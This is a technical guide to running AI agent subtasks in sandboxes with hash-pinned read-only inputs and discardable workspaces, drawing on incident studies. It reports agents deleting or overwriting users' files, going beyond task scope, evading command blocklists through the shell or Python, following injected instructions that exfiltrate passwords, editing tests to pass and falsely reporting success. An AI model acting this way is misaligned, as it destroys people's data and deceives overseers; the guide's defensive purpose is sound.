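# Running Agent Subtasks in Sandboxes with Fixed Read-Only Inputs and Discardable Changes

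## The parts of a contained subtask and how they fit together

A contained subtask is a bounded piece of work that one AI agent hands to another under conditions that limit the damage a mistake can do. The second agent reads fixed copies of its inputs and writes only to a private copy of the files it may change. Nothing it writes reaches the original files until the first agent, or a person, accepts the result. Deleting the private copy discards a bad result.

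The arrangement exists because coding agents run commands on people's own machines, with the user's privileges, and some of those commands destroy things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, 158 of them incidents with confirmed harm.

### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

A language model on its own only turns text into text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web client. A program called the harness connects the model to these tools. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call and returns the output, and the model issues its next request.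 A session may go through hundreds of these rounds.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" more broadly, to include the sandbox, the agent's memory and the checks on its work. The narrower sense is more useful for containment because it lets us ask whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox.

A harness can check every call to its own file editor because it implements the editor. It has much less control over the shell. It receives a command such as `make test` and starts the program, but it cannot check what that program then does to the disk. Zhong and colleagues describe cases in which a harness blocked deletion through its built-in tool and the agent deleted the files with a shell command instead. A sandbox restricts shell commands too. It is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program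 can reach, whichever command the model runs.

It is better to run the harness outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for a toolkit that runs agents in this way, separates the harness from the "compute" where the model's commands run, so credentials, audit logs and the records needed for recovery can stay with the harness. Putting the harness inside the sandbox is also possible and is convenient for a prototype, but a command that goes wrong then shares an environment with the program meant to supervise it.

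An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a large job into subtasks, hands them out and receives the results. A separate agent run carries out each subtask, with its own inputs and its own result. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or submit the final answer. Its delegation call carries an instruction, some context from earlier attempts, a choice of model and a list of tools, but has no field for files. The orchestrator in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns mathematical physics into proofs a computer can check, gives every sub-agent one set of files to edit and another to read as background. The set to edit is a declared write set, meaning the paths that a subtask may change, fixed before it starts.

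The same idea appears in ordinary prompts. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for the main agent to delegate coding work when the subagent can make a limited patch "in a clear write scope", and to have the subagent list the files it changed. However, a write set that exists only in a prompt depends on the model following it, and in 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model ignored explicit instructions or lost them from its working context.

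Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of the model with its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. "Isolated" here refers to the conversation, and two subagents with separate contexts can still overwrite the same file.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose an orchestrator is preparing a new release of an application. One subtask is to upgrade the date library, which the application uses to read and format dates, and to fix the tests that fail as a result. The subtask has three inputs: the project's repository at one revision, a bundle of packages that includes the new version of the library, and a test dataset. Its declared write set is `src/dates` and `tests/dates`. The file that records library versions is at the root of the repository, outside the write set, so the orchestrator will update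 the date library's entry itself if it accepts the subtask's changes. The run then has six steps.

1. The orchestrator writes the manifest, a list that gives each input's digest and the path where the subtask will find it. A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and it serves as a name for the exact bytes. An input named in this way is a pinned input. The write set goes on record at the same time.
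2. The harness mounts the inputs read-only. They appear inside the sandbox at the listed paths, and the operating system refuses any attempt to write there. Because the package bundle is among them, the agent has no need to download the library.
3. The harness creates a private workspace, which holds the files that the subtask may change. To the agent it looks like an ordinary copy of the repository. Usually it is copy-on-write: it shares the original data until something changes, and stores only the changed parts separately.
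4. The agent runs. It starts the tests, reads the failures, edits the code in `src/dates` and tries again, perhaps dozens of times. If it empties a source file by accident, it empties the private copy.
5. The harness compares the workspace with the pinned revision and lists every file that differs. The orchestrator or a person checks that those files lie inside the write set, runs the tests again and reads the changes.
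6. The orchestrator commits or discards. To commit is to accept the changes into the files of the parent, the agent or program that handed out the subtask. To discard is to drop them all.

The fifth step looks at files because the agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. In one case from Zhong and colleagues, an agent erased a file and right afterward reported that no problems had occurred.

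Pinned inputs matter most when the first attempt fails, because the second attempt starts from the same digests and therefore the same bytes. Fu and colleagues point out that without a stable environment, a failure may reflect a change in the environment rather than a defect in the program. Suppose the first attempt at the date upgrade fails and the second passes. Without pinned inputs, the orchestrator couldn't tell whether the second agent did better work or somebody had published a corrected package between the attempts.

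Existing tools come fairly close to this sequence. The shortest loop OpenAI recommends is to build a manifest, create the agent, choose where it will run, run it, and then inspect or copy the files that matter. The manifest describes the workspace's starting contents but doesn't have to fix their versions. One example in the documentation loads a bundle of instructions from the `main` branch of a Git repository. A branch points to its latest revision, so the same manifest may load different files next week.

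### When a change counts as committed

The word "commit" causes confusion because it is also the name of an operation in Git, the version-control program that most software projects use. A git commit records the current state of the files in the repository's history. Coding agents make git commits often, and an agent working on the date upgrade might make one after each repaired test so that it can return to the last good state. For containment, these changes are still uncommitted because the parent has not accepted them. If the orchestrator discards the workspace, the git commits should be discarded too.

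Whether deleting a subtask's directory also deletes its git commits depends on where the history is stored. A full private copy of the repository has its own history, so deleting the copy deletes the commits too. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes a Git worktree as a separate directory with its own files and branch that shares its repository history with the main checkout. A commit made in a worktree is therefore stored in the shared history, on the subtask's branch, and deleting the directory doesn't remove it. The parent's working files don't change, but a complete discard has to remove the branch as well.

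A subtask can also have subtasks of its own. If the agent handling the date upgrade gives the time-zone tests to another agent and accepts the result, that result is committed within the date upgrade but remains a proposal to the orchestrator. *Nested Transactions* (Moss, 1981) sets out this rule for databases. The commitment of an inner transaction "is relative", and its updates become permanent only if every transaction around it also commits.

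Some systems have no such decision point. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, the orchestrator copies back the output of some sub-agents, while others edit the project's files in place, so their changes are already there when the task ends. Editing in place saves the copying step, but rejecting the work then requires undoing it, using a record of the original files.

### Isolation, integrity and reversibility

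The word "sandboxed" covers three separate properties, and an installation can have one without the others. A run described as sandboxed is therefore not necessarily safe in every respect, though people tend to assume it is.

Isolation limits what the run can reach. In the date example, the agent doesn't need the user's passwords or other projects on the same disk, and an isolated run can't access them. Read and write access have to be considered separately. According to the documentation for Bazel, a tool that compiles and tests software, a process in its sandbox can still read any file on the machine if it knows the full path, although on systems with the right kernel support it can't modify anything outside its own directory. With that support, the sandbox would stop an agent from accidentally deleting files elsewhere on the machine, but not from reading a secret key.

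Integrity of inputs concerns what the run cannot alter. Suppose the test dataset lists a thousand dates with the correct output for each. An agent that can write to the dataset can make every test pass by changing the answers, even inside a perfectly isolated sandbox. The read-only mount prevents this for the dataset, but not for `tests/dates`, which the agent has to edit to do its job. Zhong and colleagues list several reports of agents that changed a test's assertions instead of fixing the code. Only the inspection in the fifth step can catch such changes to files inside the write set.

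Reversibility means being able to discard changes afterwards. If a sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the machine but gives it direct write access to the real project folder, the agent can still delete the project. Zhong and colleagues found reports of this. Conversely, a user who takes a snapshot of the project (a saved state to return to) and then runs the agent without a sandbox can restore the files, but can't take back a password that the agent has leaked.

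Reversibility is also incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster way to save and restore sandboxes, treats a sandbox's state as two linked parts, the files and the memory of the running programs. A rollback that restores only the files leaves the two out of step. In the date example, a test server might still hold the new library in memory after the files have gone back to the old one. This is a problem for an agent that rolls back and continues in the same sandbox, but not for an orchestrator that shuts down the whole sandbox and starts a new one. Snapshots in OpenAI's toolkit also skip storage mounted from elsewhere, so restoring one does not undo the agent's changes there. Other changes are external effects, which happen outside the workspace. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes, for example, that no filesystem snapshot can un-send a web request.

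### Transactions and build systems

The vocabulary of commit and discard comes from databases. A transaction is a group of operations that a database treats as a unit, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) defined two possible outcomes: either the system performs all the actions and the transaction commits, or none of the effects survive and it aborts. He distinguished "real" actions, such as paying out cash, which the system must hold back until the commit because nobody can undo them. He also complained that the transactions of his day could not contain other transactions. The same year, Moss designed transactions that could, in which an inner transaction can fail without aborting the outer one and only the failed part has to run again. An orchestrator relies on the same property when it discards one bad subtask and keeps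 the others.

Unlike a database transaction, a contained subtask has an inspection step between the run and the commit, because an agent can finish its work and report success when the result is wrong. A database commits when the program issues the command, on the assumption that the program is correct.

Gray recounts that some early systems used a method similar to declared write sets, trying to guess in advance what each transaction would read and write to keep conflicting transactions apart. IBM's database system IMS seems to have been the first, and it dropped the method in 1973. Locking each record when it was accessed turned out to be simpler and more efficient. The failure doesn't carry over directly to subtasks, because the inspection also compares a subtask's changes with its declared write set, which those systems did not do. But it does suggest that people are bad at predicting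 what a piece of work will touch.

The other ancestor is the build system, which turns source code into working software through many small steps. For each step, Bazel, one such system, creates a directory that holds only the inputs the developer declared. It runs the step there, moves the known outputs out and deletes the rest. On Linux it can also make the rest of the filesystem read-only, and its documentation gives the example of a faulty test that would otherwise wipe the user's home directory. Users can also choose to block network access.

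Build tools restrict what a step can read mainly to keep results correct, rather than for safety. They save time by skipping steps whose declared inputs haven't changed. If a step also reads an undeclared file and that file changes, the tool still skips the step and the developer gets a stale result. Undeclared inputs proved to be common. Two weeks after sandboxing arrived, Bazel (2015) reported that almost all of its build rules had needed fixes to conform to the new restrictions.

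A build step works much like the date upgrade. It takes declared inputs, runs in a private directory, and produces outputs to keep and leftovers to discard. A compiler given the same files will normally produce the same output, and Bazel can move that output into place without anyone reading it. But two agents given the same manifest may return quite different repairs to `src/dates`, and only one may be good, so someone has to review a repair before keeping it.

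## Deciding which agent errors to contain

Every limit on a subtask takes some effort to set up and may block legitimate work, so it helps to know which errors agents make before choosing limits. Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 public reports is the main evidence on damage to files.

### What the public reports describe

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Anthropic's Claude Code (97), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

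Besides the 158 incidents, the collection has 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks on the agent) and 83 weaknesses (flaws not shown to cause harm). The figures on impact come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and those on causes from all 290 reports.

The researchers defined the labels by working through 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched theirs, so small differences between categories shouldn't be relied on much.

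Agents overwrote files in 44% of the cases and deleted them in 39%. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or secrets, so a backup of the project alone would not have helped. In one incident, an agent copied only empty placeholders for a set of documents because their contents were stored online. It then deleted the originals, and the user lost 110 legal documents.

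Where the reports show how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by making up test results or recovery steps. Where the reports show whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial ones), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Relying on the agent to notice and undo its mistake would have failed in most of these cases, so the untouched copy has to exist before the command runs.

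Zhong and colleagues trace the causes to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. These counts add up to more than the total of 290 reports because one report can have several causes.

- **Model.** In 130 reports the model chose a wrong action. It pursued the wrong goal (76), went beyond the scope of the task (50) or used a tool incorrectly (27). In 56 it failed to follow the user's instructions, and in 21 it followed instructions that an attacker had planted in something it read.
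- **Harness.** In 147 reports a safeguard failed, most often because the agent got around it through the shell (77). In 130 the harness applied a fixed policy that was too loose or too strict for the task.
- **User.** In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had to decide on a request that didn't explain what the command would do.

The 218 don't show that harnesses are more dangerous than models, because they include reports of flaws that harmed nobody, such as a complaint that Codex on Windows asked for approval of every shell command. Also, when a model deletes the wrong folder and the harness fails to stop it, both count as causes of the same event.

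### Why instructions, command filters and approval prompts fail

The easiest protection is to tell the agent what it must not do. One Claude Code user had a rules file that prohibited `git stash drop`, a command that deletes changes set aside for later. The agent ran it anyway and destroyed three days of work. Zhong and colleagues count 38 reports of this kind, and 28 in which the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation. A better model wouldn't solve the problem of dropped instructions, because it would no longer have the text. Running a short subtask with a fresh context should mostly avoid that problem, but the model can still ignore what it has read.

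Instructions do make a difference, though. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless tasks in which it was easy to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that statement. An orchestrator should therefore put the declared write set in the instructions even if the sandbox enforces it. The instructions don't guarantee that the agent will stay within bounds, however. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agents were matching their actions against the text of the permission rather than working out the boundaries, and an orchestrator can't anticipate every boundary in writing.

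A command filter blocks or allows a command by comparing its text with a list of patterns. Codex had a built-in list that blocked `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, but in one report the agent got around it by using Python's file functions. Adding Python to the list wouldn't help much, since there are many other ways to delete a file and most uses of Python are harmless. Attackers have also gotten around lists of allowed commands by adding arguments that made pre-approved commands run arbitrary code. A lecture at UT Austin on agent permissions describes patterns of this kind as guardrails against accidents. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox's restrictions also apply to every script and program that a command starts.

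A more capable filter uses a second model to judge what a command would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. This mistake is harder to avoid in subtasks, because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, and anything in it looks authorised even if the user never wanted it. Anthropic therefore also runs the filter when the orchestrator delegates a subtask.

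The remaining option is to ask a person before each risky command, but the request usually shows the command and not its effects. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In one demonstrated attack, the script sent system files to the attacker. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products consist of a raw command on a single line. Adding a description written by the model can make the request more misleading. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a calm explanation may accompany a dangerous command, and recommends showing the harness's own warning first.

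Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with its ordinary safeguards let the damage happen in ten of them. Codex first tried each command in its sandbox. When the command failed there, Codex asked for permission to run it outside, naming the command but not indicating the damage it would do.

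People also stop reading permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with its own filter. The testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own files. The decline is more convincing than the average because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

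The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do review requests that are larger and less frequent. That favours reviewing a subtask's changes once, at the end. But asking less often also has a risk. In simulations of agents making payments, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that an attacker could split a large payment into small ones, each below the amount that required approval. The attack succeeded every time unless there was also a limit on the total.

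### What public reports cannot show

We can't tell from these reports how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed in the two years the reports cover. The 158 incidents could be one in ten thousand tasks or one in ten million. We also can't use the reports to rank products. Claude Code may lead the list because it is more dangerous, because it has more users or because its users report problems in public.

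Unrecoverable cases probably also make up a larger share of public reports than of all errors, because someone who loses a whole drive is more likely to write about it than someone who restores a file in a minute. Silent errors are underreported, because users can't report harm they never notice. The user noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where the user's awareness is known, and the cases in which the victim remained unaware came from security researchers.

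*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of sources can affect such percentages. It contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Real harm resulted from 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, but from only two of the 199 security flaws that researchers disclosed responsibly. The overall share of harmful events thus depends mostly on how many records of each type the registry contains. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raised the share to 40%. The percentages from the 290 reports could also depend heavily on the choice of sources.

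In controlled tests totaling about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three permissive harnesses, depending on the harness and model. In OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses, so a subtask's risk is hard to judge from its model alone. The researchers built every scenario to contain something the agent might wrongly touch, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday work.

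Without a reliable error rate for ordinary tasks, it makes more sense to choose limits based on what an error could destroy or reveal. An installation that holds the only copy of someone's documents needs protection against deletion even if deletions are rare.

### Matching errors to measures

The table assumes that the agent can write only to its discardable workspace. A read limit hides files the task doesn't need, and a network limit blocks connections to unapproved addresses. Most of the examples come from the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The example about the shared cluster, a group of computers that several people use, comes from Anthropic's internal incident log.

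| Kind of error | Example | Measure that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The user asks for a directory to be renamed, and the agent deletes it | Discardable workspace |
| Wrong target | The user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks a job with a similar name on a shared cluster | Network limit |
| Wrong scope | The agent searches the whole home directory for one project file | Limit on reading |
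| Wrong scope | The agent makes extra changes to files it is allowed to edit | None |
| Malformed command | The agent tries to delete a file named `~` and deletes the home directory | Discardable workspace |
| Planted instructions | A web page tells the agent to send passwords to an attacker | Limit on reading and network limit |
| Planted instructions | Hidden text in a configuration file makes the agent write malicious code | None |
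| Leaked secret | The agent prints an access token that the task doesn't need | Limit on reading |
| Leaked secret | The agent prints a password that the task does need | None |
| False report of success | The agent changes the expected test results and reports that the tests pass | Read-only inputs |
| False report of success | The agent makes up data and reports that it has fixed every bug | None |

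In the shell, an unquoted `~` stands for the user's home directory, so a missing quotation mark can turn a small deletion into the deletion of the entire home directory. A sandbox prevents this without having to interpret the command correctly, because the agent has no write access to the real home directory.

Limits on reading need deliberate setup. By default, Anthropic confines Claude Code's writes to the project but lets it read files elsewhere, because programs often need system libraries. The network limit has to cover every agent, because in the demonstration with the web page, Google's Gemini read the passwords and sent them out through a separate browser subagent. Data can also leave through approved addresses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along permitted network paths.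 A network limit also can't protect a system that the task has to reach, such as the production database that a Cursor agent erased at the company PocketOS.

The table lists "none" for extra changes inside permitted files because the agent has permission for every write it makes there. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the workspace. For example, the agent upgrading the date library might also change how the application displays dates to customers. The orchestrator can still discard that change, but has to notice it first. This is harder than noticing a deleted directory in the list of changed files, because the change is in `src/dates` among the repairs the orchestrator wanted. A narrower write set leaves less room for such changes.

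Malicious code written on an attacker's instructions is also an ordinary edit to a permitted file. Pinning the configuration file doesn't help, since a digest shows only that the bytes are unchanged, not that they are harmless. The network limit helps only during the subtask. Once the orchestrator commits the code, that code may run on a machine with full network access. Tests may also run the code earlier, during the inspection, so the orchestrator should run them in a sandbox too.

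A limit on reading can't hide a password from a subtask that needs it. If the agent prints the password, the harness sends it to the model in the command's output. The sandbox's network limit doesn't block this transfer if the harness runs outside the sandbox, and discarding the workspace afterward can't undo it. The best option is to give the subtask a password that opens only a test database, so that a leak does little damage.

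An agent can falsely report success without any forbidden access. Even with read-only test data, it can claim to have run tests it never ran. The orchestrator can expose such a claim by running the tests itself, if the work has tests. In the example from the table, the agent made up data, skipped the check against the sources, and reported that it had fixed 15 of 15 bugs in a document. No test suite would have caught this, and someone had to compare the document with its sources to discover that it was worse than before.

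## Fixing the inputs by hash and mounting them read-only

A subtask that has to start from the same inputs on every attempt needs them both pinned by hash and mounted read-only. The hash identifies the exact bytes the subtask should receive, but it can't stop anyone from changing the files afterwards. A read-only mount stops the agent from changing the files, but it doesn't ensure that the agent received the right version, and the user can still edit the originals while the agent is reading them.

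### Naming files and directories by their contents

SHA-256, the usual choice of hash function today, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one bit gives a digest that looks unrelated. Content addressing means naming data by its digest.

*Chapter 8. Secrets Revealed*, part of an online guide to Git, uses the example of a six-byte file containing the word "sweet" and a line break. Git puts a header in front (the word "blob", a space, the number 6 and a zero byte) and hashes the result with SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit output. The digest begins with `aa823728`. Anyone who creates this file in Git gets the same digest, whatever they call the file, because its name isn't part of the hashed data.

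For each directory, Git lists every entry's name, type, mode (for instance, whether a file is executable) and digest, then hashes the list. If an entry is itself a directory, its digest is the hash of its own list. In this structure, called a Merkle tree, each digest depends on all the digests below it, so the top digest fixes every file name and every byte of file content underneath.

Two people will get the same digest for the same directory only if they follow the same hashing rules. For example, they have to sort the entries, because the operating system may return them in any order. *Nix*, a thesis on software deployment (Zwinger, 2026), lists varying entry order among the common reasons repeated builds differ, along with the timestamps and file owners that ZIP and TAR archives store. Two archives of identical files can therefore have different digests, so it is usually better to hash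 the file tree than the archive.

A content-addressed store keeps each file and each directory list under its digest. Identical files take up space only once, and a new version of a large dataset adds only the files that changed and the directory lists above them. A program that fetches an object recomputes the digest and rejects the object if it doesn't match the name. According to the OCI (Open Container Initiative) specification for container images, this works even for content from an insecure source, provided that the digest itself arrived securely. The format also records each object's size, so a program can reject a download of the wrong length.

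The digest needs protection too, because an agent that can change both a file and its recorded digest can make any change pass the check. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that checks the hash of every prompt and agent definition before installing it, and signs its list of installed items with a secret key. But by default, any process running under the same user account can read the key and forge the signature, so the signature only catches accidental changes. The orchestrator should keep its manifest outside the sandbox, where the agent can't write to it.

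Verification normally happens when a file enters the store or just before the subtask starts, so it would miss any later damage to the disk. Linux's fs-verity feature can also check each block of a file against a Merkle tree whenever a program reads it, but most installations probably don't need this.

Two different files could have the same SHA-256 digest, but the chance of this happening by accident is negligible. Among *n* objects there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches by chance with probability 1/2²⁵⁶, so the chance of any match is at most about *n*²/2²⁵⁷. For a trillion objects, this is 10²⁴ divided by 2.3 × 10⁷⁷, or about 4 in 10⁵⁴. SHA-1 is vulnerable to deliberate collisions, and in 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Git has since added a check for the known attack, but SHA-256 is the safer choice for a new manifest.

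### The manifest for the date upgrade

The date upgrade depends on the programming language and system libraries that the sandbox supplies, as well as on the repository, the package bundle and the test dataset. The manifest therefore needs a fourth entry for the container image, the packaged filesystem the sandbox starts from. The digests here are invented and shortened to eight characters.

```
/                    sha256:77c2e9a1   container image
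/inputs/repository   sha256:5e1c09d4   repository, one revision
/inputs/packages     sha256:b27fa063   installed packages
/inputs/testdata     sha256:91d4e8b7   test dataset
```

The test dataset contains a file of ordinary dates and a directory, `zones`, with one file for each part of the world. Suppose somebody changes one byte in `zones/europe.csv`, so that an expected answer is 2026-03-29 instead of 2026-03-28.

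| Item | Digest before | Digest after |
|---|---|---|
| `zones/europe.csv` | 3fa19c20 | c80e417b |
| `zones/asia.csv` | 64d2b5f8 | 64d2b5f8 |
| `zones` | 0b7731ce | e95a02d6 |
| `ordinary.csv` | a1f60d93 | a1f60d93 |
| Test dataset | 91d4e8b7 | 2c38f71a |
| Manifest | d50b86e4 | 18ef93c5 |

The file's new digest changes the list for `zones`, which changes the list for the dataset, which changes the manifest. The other files keep their digests. To find the difference between two manifests, a program starts at the top and opens only the branches whose digests differ, so it never has to read `asia.csv`.

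The manifest's own digest identifies the complete set of inputs, so the log entry for each attempt needs only that one value. *Relic* (2026), a multi-agent system, records more detail when it tests a piece of work, with separate digests for the work, the tests and the program that ran them.

### Version numbers, tags and digests

Most people refer to software by a version number or by a tag such as `latest`. A registry, the server that distributes the software, looks up the name and returns whatever is currently stored under that name. The owner of a container image can move a tag to a new image at any time. Version numbers are more dependable, and npm, the main JavaScript package registry, doesn't let anyone replace a published version. But users have to trust the registry to enforce that rule, since they can't tell from the number 4.2.0 whether they got the same bytes as last week. If they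 refer to the software by its digest, a hash of its contents, they can check this themselves by hashing what they received and comparing the two.

A person can't tell from two digests which release is newer, so a manifest should also give the version number. If the registry deletes an image, the digest can't be used to recover it, so the orchestrator has to keep its own copy of anything it may need for a retry.

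Common tools already use digests, but each has gaps. A Git commit hash covers every tracked file and the history before it, but not untracked files such as installed packages or local settings. For a submodule, which is a repository nested inside another, Git records only a commit hash and has to get the files from elsewhere.

In the OCI specification, the parts of a container image form a Merkle graph, so one digest fixes all the files. As Zwinger notes, every container made from an image starts with the same filesystem. *Relic* requires this for its formal tests and accepts an image only by its full SHA-256 digest. It also fixes the processor type, which is sensible because a digest may refer to an index, a list of images for different processors, and two machines can then run different images under the same digest.

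An image digest doesn't cover the settings passed to a container at startup, the kernel it shares with the host machine, or anything already in memory. *Readie* (2026) starts Python sandboxes quickly by restoring a snapshot in which packages are already loaded. If one of those packages modifies others as it loads, the modification also affects programs that never import that package. Readie can leave such packages out of its snapshots and load them only on request.

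A lock file lists the exact version of every package that a package manager has chosen for a project, including packages that other packages need. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared seven package managers in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* and found that all except Gradle, which is common in Java projects, also record checksums. However, if the lock file conflicts with the project's own list of required packages, an ordinary `npm` or `pnpm` installation silently overrides the lock file. The command `npm ci` and pnpm's `--frozen-lockfile` option stop with an error instead, so a harness should use those. Even a strictly enforced lock file covers only packages, so the language version and system libraries can still vary.

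Nix is a package manager that gives each package its own directory, with a name such as `b6gvzjyb2pg0kjfwrjmg1vfhh54ad73z-firefox-33.1`. For packages that Nix builds, the first part of the name is usually computed from the package's sources, dependencies and build instructions, as Nix's *Input-addressing derivation outputs* explains, rather than from the built files. The same recipe can produce different bytes on another day, for instance if the compiler writes the date into the program.

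For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection dating from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% still built, but the share that matched the original byte for byte ranged from 69% to 91% and was generally higher for later snapshots. Build dates accounted for about 15% of the mismatches. The researchers used prebuilt dependencies from Nix's official cache, so rebuilding everything from source might produce more mismatches. An orchestrator that uses Nix should therefore hash the finished files and put that digest in the manifest.

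Nix is stricter about downloads. The recipe includes the expected digest in advance, and Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* explains that the build fails if the downloaded files don't match it. Because of this check, the download step may use the network, which ordinary build steps may not. The orchestrator can prepare the package bundle in the same way before the subtask starts.

### How a read-only mount works

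When a program tries to open a file for writing, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the file is on a read-only mount. If it is, the attempt fails with the error "Read-only file system", regardless of the file's owner or permissions. Deleting and renaming fail in the same way. Every program has to go through the kernel, so the agent can't avoid the restriction by switching tools.

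An agent could avoid the read-only restriction by changing the mount. On Linux this requires administrator privileges, so the sandbox must withhold them. In a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, agents often have these privileges. The host must then enforce the restriction from outside, because the agent could switch off a setting enforced only inside the virtual machine.

Removing write permission from the input files is simpler, but it is much weaker protection if the agent runs under the account that owns them. The owner can restore the permission with a single `chmod` command, and an agent may try this after a "Permission denied" error. Deleting a file requires write permission on its directory, not on the file itself, so `rm -f` removes a write-protected file from a writable directory without prompting. Many editors save by creating a new file and replacing the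 old one with it, which also bypasses the protection.

Permissions protect the inputs more reliably when a different account owns them and the agent isn't an administrator. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a system that produces mathematical proofs, uses permissions to keep each subagent from altering earlier subagents' work. A subagent can read the material it needs but write only to its own directory. The system can also hash the stored files, which would reveal a change that the permissions failed to prevent.

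### Ways around a read-only mount

A program doesn't always read the file that the manifest lists. Package managers and compilers keep caches, often in the user's home directory, and take files from there when they can. If several subtasks share a writable cache, one of them can leave a damaged package in it and the next will use that package, even though both received the correct bundle. Giving each subtask its own cache inside its private workspace prevents this, as does preparing the cache in advance and mounting it read-only like any other input.

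Install scripts are programs that a package runs when somebody installs it. The package's digest covers the script but not the files it downloads, so two installations of the same pinned package may differ. Some scripts also write into the package's own directory, which fails on a read-only mount. It is better to install the package first, then hash and pin the result, than to make the mount writable, which is the quickest way to clear the error. This is why the bundle in the date example contains installed packages.

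A symbolic link, which is a small file containing the path of another file, can point outside the read-only mount. If `/inputs/testdata/latest.csv` is a link to a file in the workspace, the kernel follows it, so the agent can change what the tests read by editing that file. The directory's digest doesn't change, because it covers the path in the link and not the contents of the linked file. Before accepting a directory as an input, the orchestrator should reject links that point outside it or replace them with copies of the files.

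A hard link is harder to spot because it is a second name for the same file. If an input has a second name in a writable directory, writing through that name changes the input. Linux doesn't allow a program to create a hard link from one mount to another, so the agent can't create such a link from inside the sandbox, but one may already exist. For example, the package manager pnpm often saves space by hard-linking a project's packages to a shared store. An agent that edits one of those packages for debugging may also change the copy that every other project uses.

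The same problem arises if a directory appears twice in the sandbox, for example read-only at `/inputs` and again inside a writable home directory. Also, on Linux, making the input directory read-only doesn't automatically do the same for other filesystems mounted below it.

A read-only mount can't prevent the agent from copying the dataset to the workspace, changing the expected answers that its code fails to match, and pointing the tests in `tests/dates` at the copy. To catch this, the orchestrator has to rerun the tests with its own settings or check the changes for the new path.

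### Agent systems that mount inputs read-only

Several current systems separate readable inputs from a writable area. Cloudera's *Tool Execution* describes a sandbox in which tools read from `/workflow_data` and can write only to `/workspace`. *Readie* shares one read-only system image among all its sandboxes and stores each sandbox's changes in a copy-on-write layer in memory. This avoids a lot of copying because the image contains many Python packages.

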